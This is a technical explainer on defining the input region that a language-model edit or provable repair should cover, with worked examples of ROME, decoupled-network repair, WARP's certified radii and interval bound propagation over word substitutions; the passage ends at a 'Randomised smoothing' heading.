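# Defining the input region that a language model edit or repair should cover

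## What does it mean for an edit to cover a region of inputs?

Model editing changes one particular aspect of a trained language model's behaviour without training the whole model again. Usually the edit corrects a factual answer, either because the fact has changed, as when a head of state leaves office, or because the model learned something false from its training text. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of software and hardware, call the same kind of change a repair.

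An editor starts from one or a few example inputs, but the edit should also change the answers to related inputs. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the US presidency. After an edit to the answer for "the president", a question about the head of government should get the new name too, while the answer about the prime minister of the UK should stay the same. The region an edit covers is the set of inputs to which it should apply, including those the editor never supplied.

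### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a GPT-type model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens $x = [x_1, \ldots, x_T]$ and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and repeats this step.

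The first step inside the model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for that token, and adds a second vector for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. At layer $l$ and position $i$ the model computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which gathers information from the current and earlier positions. The term $m$ comes from a small feedforward network (an MLP) that works on one position at a time. The running total $h$ is a hidden activation, the vector at a given layer and position for a given input.

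From the last activation at the last position the model computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores to probabilities without altering their order. To ask whether a wanted token $w$ wins, it is enough to look at the logit gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}_w(x) = z_w(x) - \max_{c \neq w} z_c(x)$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the score of token $c$ on input $x$. If $w$ is "Rome" with a score of 14, and the highest-scoring other token is "Paris" with 12, the gap is 2. The gap is positive exactly when $w$ is the single most probable next token. Some evaluations use a weaker criterion. On their harder dataset, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective when the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both.

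### Moving the Eiffel Tower

One example is an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Meng and colleagues present this edit on their paper's project page, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters a single weight matrix in one of the middle layers. The edited model places the tower in Rome when a prompt is about traveling there from Berlin, and it suggests places in Rome when a prompt asks about nearby sights. A false fact makes a good test because the model gives it a low score before the edit, so the edit can't succeed by slightly raising the score of an answer that was already likely.

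A LessWrong post, *But is it really in Rome?*, reports further prompts, mostly for GPT-2, that test an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Prompts containing the words "Eiffel Tower" produced Rome. Prompts that approached the fact from the other direction, without those words, produced the same kind of answers as the unedited model, and those that started from Paris still placed the tower there. The evidence is a handful of prompts, and the post's author warns that some of the results change with the wording. More prompts wouldn't settle whether the edit failed or those prompts lay outside what it was supposed to cover. The author also asks what "the famous tower in Paris" should refer to after the edit, and one commenter argues that the task would be underspecified even for someone with ideal editing powers.

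### The specification has two conditions

Write $f$ for the original model and $f'$ for the edited one. The target region $T$ is the set of inputs on which the edited model must give the new answer, and the preserved set $P$ is the set on which it must behave as before. The specification is then:

1. For every $x$ in $T$, the new answer wins: $\mathrm{gap}_{\text{Rome}}(x) > 0$ in $f'$.
2. For every $x$ in $P$, the output stays the same: $f'(x) = f(x)$, or, with a tolerance $m$, $D(f(x), f'(x)) \le m$.

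$D$ is a measure of how much two outputs differ. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

The tolerance needs more thought than it usually gets. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to preserve the scores as well as the answers, since an application may use the probabilities. Preserving only the answers is a much weaker requirement, because the probability in a yes/no classifier can change a lot without crossing one half. They capped the sum of KL divergences over a sample of other inputs at $m$. No term in that sum can be negative, so the cap would also bound the change on each input in the sample. In training, though, they replaced the cap with a penalty estimated from random subsets, which doesn't guarantee a bound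 for any one input.

They also tried capping the size of the weight change instead of the change in outputs. That version kept only 45% of the original predictions on a fact-checking task and 47% on question answering, while the KL version kept about 98% on both. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, which is a good reason to write condition 2 in terms of outputs.

Published definitions differ on which inputs belong to $T$ and $P$. Wang and colleagues define $T$ as all texts that express the edited subject and relation, and $P$ as everything else, where outputs must stay identical. The more recent *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds to $T$ every query whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, and puts queries that depend on unrelated knowledge in $P$.

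An input in neither $T$ nor $P$ is unconstrained. If "Name a famous tower in Paris" is in neither set, the edited model can answer "the Eiffel Tower", "the Tour Montparnasse" or gibberish and still meet its specification. Proofs about edits tend to leave most of the input space unconstrained, because they cover only the regions that somebody specified. Wang and colleagues' definition leaves no such gap, so an input that belongs in the target region but is mistakenly left out of $T$ falls into the preserved set. If $T$ misses "To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to", the specification *requires* the old answer there. With a gap between the two sets, the same omission would only have left the answer unconstrained.

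It can be unclear whether an input belongs in the target region. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what an edit should imply. An edit request is typically a bare pair, such as the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London", and has no source or context. Similarly, the pair (Eiffel Tower, Rome) doesn't specify whether the tower moved or was always in Rome. If it moved last year, "In 1950 the Eiffel Tower stood in" should still end with "Paris". If it was always in Rome and the model was wrong, the same prompt belongs in the target region and should end with "Rome".

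### Why a region of text is harder to draw than a region of images

Much of the mathematics for proving things about neural networks was developed for image classifiers, where there is a natural way to define a region. For a picture of a cat, the region can be every image made by changing the brightness of each pixel by up to some small amount. Nearly all of these images still show the same cat. The region omits many other pictures of the cat, such as a rotated copy, whose pixels differ too much from the original, but it includes very few images that don't belong.

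A sentence has no continuous neighbourhood of inputs around it, as an image does. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that images live in a continuous space where every point is a valid image, whereas sentences form a discrete set. Changing one word can reverse what the model should say. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but it should avoid that answer after "The Eiffel Tower is not in". Sentences with the same meaning may also share almost no words. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine, whether the user asks "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?" The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

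One can define the region as a ball in embedding space, since that space is continuous. But only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a ball correspond to any sentence, and sentences with different meanings can have nearby embeddings. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Listing the inputs one by one isn't an option either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, the number of sequences exactly ten tokens long is

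$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{46}$$

or about $10^{47}$. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need some $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. Most of these sequences are junk, but that helps less than one might hope. If only one in $10^{30}$ made sense, around $10^{17}$ would remain, and ten tokens is a short prompt.

### Three tests for a candidate region

A definition of the target region should include every input that belongs and exclude those that don't. It should also be possible to check, either by deciding whether a given input is in the region or by establishing that the edit works on every input in it.

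Three simple definitions of the region for the Eiffel Tower edit show the conflict between including the right inputs and making the region easy to check. If the region contains only the edited sentence, it has no false inclusions (inputs whose meaning does not belong) and can be checked with a single run of the model, but it omits nearly everything the editor cared about. If it contains every text with the string "Eiffel Tower", a text search can determine membership, but the region includes "The architect of the Eiffel Tower was", where Rome would be an absurd answer, and omits "The iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built in 1889 stands in". If it contains every input that asks, in any wording, which city the tower is in, it has the right members by definition, but there is no procedure for finding them.

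Omitting a wording matters because correcting one wording of a fact may not correct the others. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons behind each wording of a fact and found that, for 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8b, different wordings relied on largely different neurons. When they erased the neurons for one wording of such a fact, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.04 out of 1, against 0.30 for facts whose wordings shared more neurons. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score to 0.40 but roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The intervention is blunt, scoring only 0.34 on the wording it targeted, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The overall pattern is plausible, though, and it means that an editor should specify each wording the edit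 is meant to cover.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) studies edits that remove a skill from a small network, and it states removal as a claim about every point in a box of input vectors. A certificate is a proof that the box contains no counterexample. The paper proves that testing a finite number of inputs can't replace such a proof if the tester is deterministic and sees only the model's outputs. Any such tester that approves a repaired model will also approve some model in which the skill survives.

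A few extra neurons can produce a narrow spike in a gap between test points and exactly zero at every test point. In one demonstration, an edited network passed on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs, but a solver then found an input where the skill was still intact, in a band 0.0006 wide. Such pockets also occurred, rarely, in networks that nobody had rigged. A search over 80 trained networks for each input size found none among networks with two or three inputs and three among those with four or five.

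The theorem concerns continuous regions. Token sequences of limited length form a finite set, so exhaustive testing could in principle verify an edit on text, but the figure of $10^{47}$ makes this infeasible in practice. The theorem also does not cover random sampling, which may support a statistical claim about how often the edit fails but cannot prove that it never does.

Uddin and colleagues note that a guarantee over a region holds on every part of it, and that guarantees over several regions combine into one over their union. A proof over a tiny region is therefore easier to get but covers less, so any report of the result should state the region's size. Their guarantees cover only small networks and need a skill with a decidable specification, meaning that some procedure can determine the right behaviour for each input. Repair methods that prove condition 1 over a polytope, a flat-sided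 region of vectors, need somebody to supply the polytope. Nobody has written such a specification for "every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is".

### CounterFact and zsRE

Most editing research uses a small sample of prompts in place of the region. CounterFact, built by Meng and colleagues, is one of two datasets that supply many of these samples. It has 21,919 records, each specifying an edit that would make the model state one false fact. The records draw on ParaRel, an existing collection of hand-written sentence templates, and each includes rewordings of the edited prompt and prompts about similar subjects. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location, the similar subjects might be the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées, which the model should still place in Paris.

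zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is older and began as a question-answering dataset, which Levy and colleagues published in 2017. De Cao and colleagues adopted it as an editing test because it came with paraphrases of its questions written by people. Later researchers added to each record an unrelated question, drawn at random from the rest of the dataset, to check that its answer doesn't change.

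## What does provable repair guarantee over a region?

Provable repair changes a model's weights so that its outputs provably satisfy a given condition for every input in a specified set, whereas benchmarks such as CounterFact test an edit on a sample of prompts. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) developed two versions in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Point repair covers a finite list of inputs, and polytope repair covers polytopes, each of which contains infinitely many points. They tested these methods on image classifiers and a small network for aircraft collision avoidance, whose inputs are already vectors of numbers. For text, the region would have to be defined in the space of embeddings or hidden activations.

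### The specification and the decoupled network

A specification is a triple $(X, A, b)$. In point repair, $X$ is the list of inputs, and each $x$ in it has its own matrix $A^x$ and vector $b^x$. The repaired network $N'$ must satisfy

$$A^x N'(x) \le b^x \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Here $N'(x)$ is the vector of output scores, and each row of $A^x$ expresses one linear inequality on them. For example, the requirement that Rome's score exceed Paris's by at least 0.5 becomes $z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}} \le -0.5$. Requiring Rome to outscore every other token in a 50,000-token vocabulary takes 49,999 such rows. In polytope repair, the inequalities must hold for every point $x$ of each polytope $P$ in $X$.

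The triple does not include a separate set of inputs whose answers must be preserved. An editor can add such inputs to $X$ and require their old answers, but this protects only those inputs. For all others, Sotoudeh and Thakur rely on making the weight change as small as possible, which De Cao and colleagues' experiments showed can be weak protection.

A ReLU unit passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into polytopes and the output inside each is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Finding the change is hard because the weights determine both the linear function in each polytope and the boundaries between polytopes. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's one-dimensional illustration, raising a single weight from 1 to 2 moves a boundary from $x = 1$ to $x = 0.5$. Changing a weight can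 therefore change which linear function applies at a fixed input, and repairing even one layer is NP-hard.

They get around this with a decoupled network, which runs two copies side by side. The activation copy keeps the original weights and decides which units are on. The value copy computes the output, with each of its units on or off according to its twin. The repair changes one layer of the value copy only, so the boundaries can't move, and the output becomes an exactly linear function of the weight changes $\Delta$:

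$$N'(x) = N(x) + J^x \Delta$$

where $J^x$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights of that layer. Substituting this into the specification gives linear inequalities in $\Delta$, which a standard linear-programming solver can handle. The solver returns the smallest change that works, or a proof that no change to that layer of the decoupled network does. For smooth units such as tanh, the value copy uses the tangent line at the twin's input, so point repair does not need a piecewise-linear network.

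### Why the corners are enough

Polytope repair has to turn infinitely many conditions into finitely many. Suppose that a polytope lies inside one linear piece and has vertices (corners) $v_1, \ldots, v_k$. Every point of it is a weighted average of the corners, $x = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. On that piece the output at $x$ is the same weighted average of the outputs at the corners. So if every corner satisfies the condition,

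$$A N'(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i A N'(v_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i b = b$$

and every other point satisfies it too. When the polytope crosses several pieces, the algorithm cuts it along the boundaries and checks the corners of each part. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners key points.

For a small example, take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units whose output is the logit gap for "Rome":

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad \mathrm{gap} = 3 - 2p + 4q$$

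Suppose the target region is the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the gap must be at least 0.5 everywhere on it. Unit $p$ is on throughout the square. Unit $q$ switches on at the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, which cuts a triangle off the lower left corner.

| Key point | Part of the square | Gap before repair | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | triangle | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | both | −1 | 0.5 |
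| (0, 1) | both | −1 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | remainder | 1 | 2.5 |
| (0, 2) | remainder | 1 | 2.5 |
| (2, 2) | remainder | 5 | 6.5 |

Before the repair, all four corners of the square pass, but another answer scores higher than "Rome" in a diagonal band that covers a quarter of the square. Of all the corners, only the two created by the cut fail.

$\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the changes to the weight on $x_1$, the weight on $x_2$ and the constant in $p$. At (1, 0) the gap becomes $-1 - 2(\Delta_1 + \Delta_3)$, which is at least 0.5 when $\Delta_1 + \Delta_3 \le -0.75$. The point (0, 1) requires $\Delta_2 + \Delta_3 \le -0.75$. Changing $q$ does not help inside the triangle, because $q$ is off there. The change with the smallest total absolute size is $\Delta_3 = -0.75$ alone, which lowers the constant in $p$ from 1 to 0.25 and raises the gap by 1.5 across the whole square.

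The repair also raises the gap outside the square. At (5, −4), well away from the target region, the gap goes from −1 to 0.5, so the network now outputs "Rome" there as well. The proof is still correct because the specification doesn't cover that point.

### The cost of corners

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest digit experiment, the region was 100 line segments, each from a clean image to a foggy version of it. These segments produced 16,024 key points. Their software could find the linear pieces only for one- and two-dimensional polytopes, so for a safety property defined over five dimensions they repaired ten two-dimensional slices.

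BERT, a widely used transformer for classifying text, represents each token by a vector of 768 numbers. A box around one such vector has

$$2^{768} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{231}$$

corners, before any cutting along boundaries. A box around a ten-token sentence has 7,680 dimensions and about $10^{2312}$ corners.

A region can have fewer corners. For example, the set of all weighted averages of ten paraphrases' vectors has at most ten. The number of linear pieces then becomes the obstacle. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an estimate that it grows like $m^n$ for a network with $m$ units and a polytope of $n$ dimensions, so 1,000 units and nine dimensions would suggest about $10^{27}$ pieces. The exact reduction to corners fails for transformers in any case, because attention multiplies activations by one another and most transformers use smooth activation functions.

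### Later repairs of whole regions

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, keep the original weights and add a small patch network. For a faulty input, they take the linear piece $\mathcal{A}$ that contains it. The patch equals a linear correction on $\mathcal{A}$ and drops to zero just outside. They prove that, if the drop is steep enough, the output doesn't change on any piece that does not touch $\mathcal{A}$, and any neighbouring piece that met the specification before still meets it. Decoupling provides no such guarantee about a preserved set. They also object that a decoupled network can be discontinuous. In the example above, the repaired gap would jump by 1.5 at the line $x_1 + x_2 = -1$, where the activation copy switches $p$ on.

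The corner test can also check an existing patch. Fu and Li illustrate their method on a network whose output should stay between 0 and 2. On the faulty piece the output is $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and the corners are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). Their printed patch, $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, lowers the output at the last corner to −0.3, which is out of range. The patch $-\tfrac12 x_1 - x_2 + \tfrac12$ keeps the output in range at all four corners. The error in the printed patch looks like a slip in the illustration and doesn't affect the theorem.

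The bigger limitation for editing is that the target region is whichever linear piece contains the faulty input. Training shaped that piece, and nothing ties it to the input's meaning. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Fu and Li's method on handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. After the method had repaired 100 images with a given kind of corruption, average accuracy on other images with the same corruption rose from 75.26% to 75.39%. Ma and colleagues liken the method to a look-up table. They were testing a competing method, but the result is what one would expect from a patch confined to tiny regions.

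ProRepair repairs a network without using the region's corners. It splits the network into early layers, which extract features, and late layers, which classify. The preimage of the correct answer is the set of feature vectors that the late layers classify correctly. ProRepair finds a small box inside the preimage, close to the faulty input's features, and then trains the early layers until the features fall inside the box. To cover a region, it searches for the input that violates the condition most, repairs that one, and runs a verifier that bounds the network's output over the region. If the verifier can't confirm the condition, ProRepair halves the region along the dimension that matters most and tries again, a step called property refinement. The algorithm returns a network only after the verifier has confirmed every part of the region.

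ProRepair, the method from Ma and colleagues, repaired all 36 collision-avoidance networks in their test, while APRNN, the best earlier method, repaired 8. ProRepair took at most 21 seconds per network and ended with 22 to 445 sub-regions. APRNN enumerates corners, and a single 16-dimensional box, which has 65,536 corners, took it more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. Ma and colleagues say they can handle spaces with 18 times as many dimensions. Measured from APRNN's 16, that would be 288 dimensions, well short of the 768 that BERT uses to represent a single token. The guarantee covers only the target region, and the paper reports measured accuracy for other inputs.

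### WARP: repair of a text classifier

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies provable repair to text classifiers. It repairs BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2) or whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The repairs target adversarial sentences, mostly produced by automated attacks that alter a text slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

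They sidestep attention by editing a single 768 × 768 weight matrix $W$ that comes after all the attention layers, just before the final classification layer. For a given sentence $x$, everything before $W$ produces a fixed hidden activation $v(x)$, which the repair doesn't alter. The only nonlinearity left between $W$ and the scores is one activation function $\sigma$:

$$s = W_c\,\sigma(Wv + b) + b_c$$

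where $W_c$ is the matrix of the classification layer. The logit gap is still not linear in $W$, so Hsu and colleagues use a first-order approximation, the straight-line estimate given by the derivatives at the current weights:

$$\mathrm{gap}(v; W + \Delta W) \approx \mathrm{gap}(v; W) + \langle a, \beta \rangle$$

The vector $\beta$ lists the adjustable coefficients of the weight change, which they restrict to rank 2 (every column of $\Delta W$ combines the same two directions). The vector $a$ holds the derivatives of the gap with respect to those coefficients. With a repair set $S$ of sentences to correct and a remain set $P$ of sentences to preserve, each step solves

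$$\min_{\beta,\,\xi}\ \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} \xi_i$$

subject to

$$\langle a_i, \beta\rangle + \xi_i \ge \gamma_s - \mathrm{gap}_i \ \ (i \in S), \qquad \langle a_j, \beta\rangle \ge \gamma_h - \mathrm{gap}_j \ \ (j \in P), \qquad \xi_i \ge 0$$

This is a convex quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints, so a solver can find the optimum efficiently. The constraints on $S$ require a gap of at least $\gamma_s = 1$ in favour of the correct label, but the slack variables $\xi_i$ let a repair sentence temporarily fall short, with a penalty of $\lambda = 50$ per unit. Sentences in $P$ have no slack and must keep a gap of at least $\gamma_h = 0.3$ in favour of their existing label. After each step, the algorithm recomputes the derivatives at the new weights and solves again, until every repair sentence has an actual gap of at least 1.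 This took four to six rounds in the experiments.

### What WARP proves

The guarantee for the repair set is exact, because the algorithm succeeds only once it has computed the true gap of every listed sentence and found it large enough. But running any classifier on the same 108 sentences would establish as much about their labels. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur accept this consequence and count fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until every listed image is classified correctly. The quadratic program adds a way to find suitable weights, but it doesn't always succeed. For example, with a rank-1 change, it had no solution for BERT on RTE.

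The guarantee for the remain set depends on a first-order approximation, because the constraint bounds the estimated gap, which can differ from the true one. Hsu and colleagues also checked the repair on the true network, and this check matters more than the theorem. On SST-2, 798 of the 800 remain sentences reached the margin of 0.3 with DistilBERT and 786 with BERT, and all 800 kept their label with both models. They report 100% accuracy on both the repair set and the remain set in all four combinations of model and task.

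Before the repair, Hsu and colleagues briefly fine-tune $W$ and the classification layer on eight other examples to make the gap easier to move. The labels to preserve are those of this fine-tuned model, not the original. On SST-2, the original DistilBERT agreed with 98.1% of the fine-tuned model's labels, so about 15 of the 800 had already changed before the repair began.

Their remaining guarantee covers a region with infinitely many points. A Lipschitz constant caps how fast a function can change. Hsu and colleagues use

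$$L = \lVert W \rVert_2 \, \lVert W_c \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and the activation functions they use add nothing to the product. For each repaired sentence the certified radius is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{gap}}{2L}$$

The gap is a difference of two scores, so it can change at a rate of up to $\sqrt{2}L$. Moving $v$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any direction therefore lowers the gap by at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ has a 2 in its denominator, at least 29% of the gap remains, so the label stays the same.

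This step uses no first-order approximation in the weights. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, the reported radii imply that $L$ is about 2.9, so a sentence with a gap of exactly 1 has a radius of 0.17. The median radius on SST-2 is 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. On RTE, it is 0.305 for DistilBERT and 0.028 for BERT.

WARP's target region is a list of sentences plus a small ball around each sentence's vector deep inside the model. Balls around a sentence's input embeddings differ because they have to pass through the attention layers.

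### How much the balls contain

To test how conservative the certified radius is, Hsu and colleagues drew 1,000 random perturbations for each sentence from steadily larger balls and recorded when the label first flipped. No label flipped inside the certified radius. For DistilBERT, the median first flip came at 25 times the radius on both tasks. For BERT, it came at 250 times the radius on RTE and 400 times on SST-2. However, the labels of 37 of DistilBERT's 108 SST-2 sentences flipped within 20 times the radius.

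They conclude that the true robustness is far greater than the certificate. I think that conclusion is justified only for random noise. In 768 dimensions, a random step of length $R$ moves only about $R/28$ along any particular direction, and the one that moves farthest in that direction out of 1,000 such steps moves about $R/9$. If the gap changes roughly linearly near $v$, a flip under random noise at 25 radii is consistent with a flip at about 3 radii in the worst direction.

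Real sentences lie much further out. Of 1,207 adversarial sentences that the SST-2 repair hadn't used, only 5 came within 20 radii of any repaired vector in DistilBERT, and the median distance was 36.9 radii. The repair raised accuracy on these sentences from 22.3% to 69.0%, compared with 50.2% for fine-tuning the whole model. Accuracy after the repair fell steadily with distance, from 87.8% between 20 and 25 radii to 46.8% beyond 50. The certificate explains almost none of the improvement, because at most five of the sentences could have been inside a certified ball.

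### Inputs that nobody listed

For SST-2, Hsu and colleagues used 800 Yelp reviews as the remain set and measured general accuracy on 2,000 others. After provable repair of DistilBERT, all 800 reviews in the remain set kept their labels, but general accuracy fell from 98.2% to 91.4%, which is about 136 more wrong answers. Fine-tuning the whole model also corrected all the repair sentences and left general accuracy at 93.6%, but it came with no proof.

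They then varied the size of the remain set with the repair set fixed:

| Reviews in the remain set | General accuracy | Accuracy on new adversarial sentences | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% | 1.057 |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% | 0.305 |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% | 0.255 |
| 400 | 86.5% | 70.3% | 0.226 |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% | 0.211 |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% | 0.138 |

The top row is the strangest. Its two-label classifier is right 0.8% of the time, so the repair has in effect swapped the labels. Swapping easily corrects 108 sentences that are all wrong, and it satisfies the repair guarantee with the widest radius in the table. It also explains the high score on new adversarial sentences. The model was right on 20.9% of those just before the repair, so swapping every label would give 79.1%, almost exactly the observed score. A repair can therefore score well on held-out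 faults even if it has nothing to do with what the sentences mean.

Adding reviews to the remain set restores general accuracy but shrinks the radius and lowers accuracy on new adversarial sentences. Losses on unlisted inputs aren't always this large. Nawas and colleagues repaired 2,000 images in an image classifier by editing only its last layer, and accuracy on other images fell by just 0.12%. No theorem guaranteed that result, though, and they found that the same approach worked poorly on non-transformer image classifiers. A language model would be a harder case than WARP's classifiers, because its preserved set includes far more than Yelp reviews and the correct token must outscore tens of thousands of others instead of one.

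## Can the region be a set of allowed word substitutions?

WARP's certified balls contained almost no new sentences, partly because a ball of vectors has no natural connection to text. An editor can instead build the region from text by listing the permitted replacements for each word in the edited prompt and taking every sentence the lists can produce. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used such sets to prove that text classifiers keep their label when an attacker swaps words for similar ones. The same sets could serve as the target region of an edit.

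### How many prompts the lists produce

Let $S(x,i)$ be the set of words allowed at position $i$ of a prompt $x$, including the original word. The region is

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

and the edit works on it if $\mathrm{gap}_{\text{Rome}}(\tilde{x}) > 0$ for every member. Take the prompt "The famous Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and suppose that three of its words have five alternatives each:

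- "famous": renowned, celebrated, noted, iconic, legendary
- "located": situated, sited, found, positioned, placed
- "city": town, metropolis, municipality, borough, capital

Each of the three positions offers six choices, so the region has $6^3 = 216$ prompts. Ten such positions would give about 60 million prompts, and forty would give about $10^{31}$. The median region for the movie reviews in Jia and colleagues' IMDB dataset also has about $10^{31}$ texts, and the largest has $10^{271}$.

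Jia and colleagues start each list from a word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space that others had adjusted to push antonyms apart. They drop neighbours that are too far away or that make the sentence much less probable according to a language model. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) takes synonyms from a paraphrase database, keeps those with the same part of speech, and caps the number of swaps. In the Eiffel Tower example, a cap of one swap leaves 16 prompts and a cap of two leaves 91.

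A computer can run all 216 prompts, which proves the condition for any model, however deep. Huang and colleagues did this for short movie-review sentences, where three synonym swaps gave at most 5,136 variants. They also allowed typing errors, and there one classifier they had trained on adversarial examples scored 74.9% against an automated attack but only 25.8% when they tried every variant. Prompts in factual editing are usually short, so enumeration is often the simplest proof. Long texts and long lists need a method that takes less computation.

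### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the separate runs with one calculation on ranges of numbers. At each position it draws the smallest box around the vectors of the allowed words. If $\ell$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values of each coordinate, the box has centre $\mu = (\ell + u)/2$ and radius $r = (u - \ell)/2$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns these into

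$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry made positive. The absolute values account for the worst case, in which every coordinate moves in whichever direction pushes the output furthest. An increasing function such as ReLU then needs to act only on the two ends of each interval. The last step compares the lowest possible score of the wanted answer with the highest possible score of each rival.

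Suppose that one position allows "located", "situated" and "found", whose vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). A toy network computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_{\text{Rome}} = 2h_1 - h_2, \quad z_{\text{Paris}} = h_1 + h_2$$

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
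| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| $h_1$ | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| $z_{\text{Rome}}$ | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 to 8 |
| $z_{\text{Paris}}$ | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 5 |

The worst-case gap is 3 − 5 = −2, so IBP can't certify the edit. But the actual gaps for the three words are 2, 4 and 3, so "Rome" always scores higher. Some of the slack comes from the box, which contains points such as (2, 1) that belong to no word. Most of it comes from bounding each quantity separately, which ignores how they depend on one another. The worst case combines a score of 5 for Paris, which requires $h_1$ to be 4, with a score of 3 for Rome, which requires $h_1$ to be 2.

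A box around every position also covers sentences in which all the words have changed at once. To respect a cap of $\delta$ swaps, Huang and colleagues start with the original sentence and every single-swap variant, then move each variant $\delta$ times as far from the original. The shape with these points as its corners contains every sentence with up to $\delta$ swaps. When $\delta = 2$, for example, a sentence with two swaps lies halfway between two of the moved variants. The Eiffel Tower prompt would need 16 corners. They pass each corner through the first layer, record the minimum and maximum of every unit, and use ordinary intervals in later layers.

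Jia and colleagues made the bounds useful by training the classifier to keep its worst-case loss small. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is proven to give the correct label across the whole region. On IMDB, their best network reached a certified accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 0.1% for the same design with ordinary training. Checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and an editor who wants to change one fact can't retrain the whole model to tighten the bounds.

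### Why the bounds fail in deep models

The slack compounds from layer to layer. For example, suppose a linear layer maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Applying it twice returns the original point, so the true set of vectors doesn't grow. But IBP multiplies the radius by $\sqrt{2}$ each time, because taking absolute values removes the cancellation. After 24 such layers, the calculated radius is 4,096 times too large.

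Attention makes this worse because it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, and IBP must bound the worst combination of them. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried IBP on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* and got no usable certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

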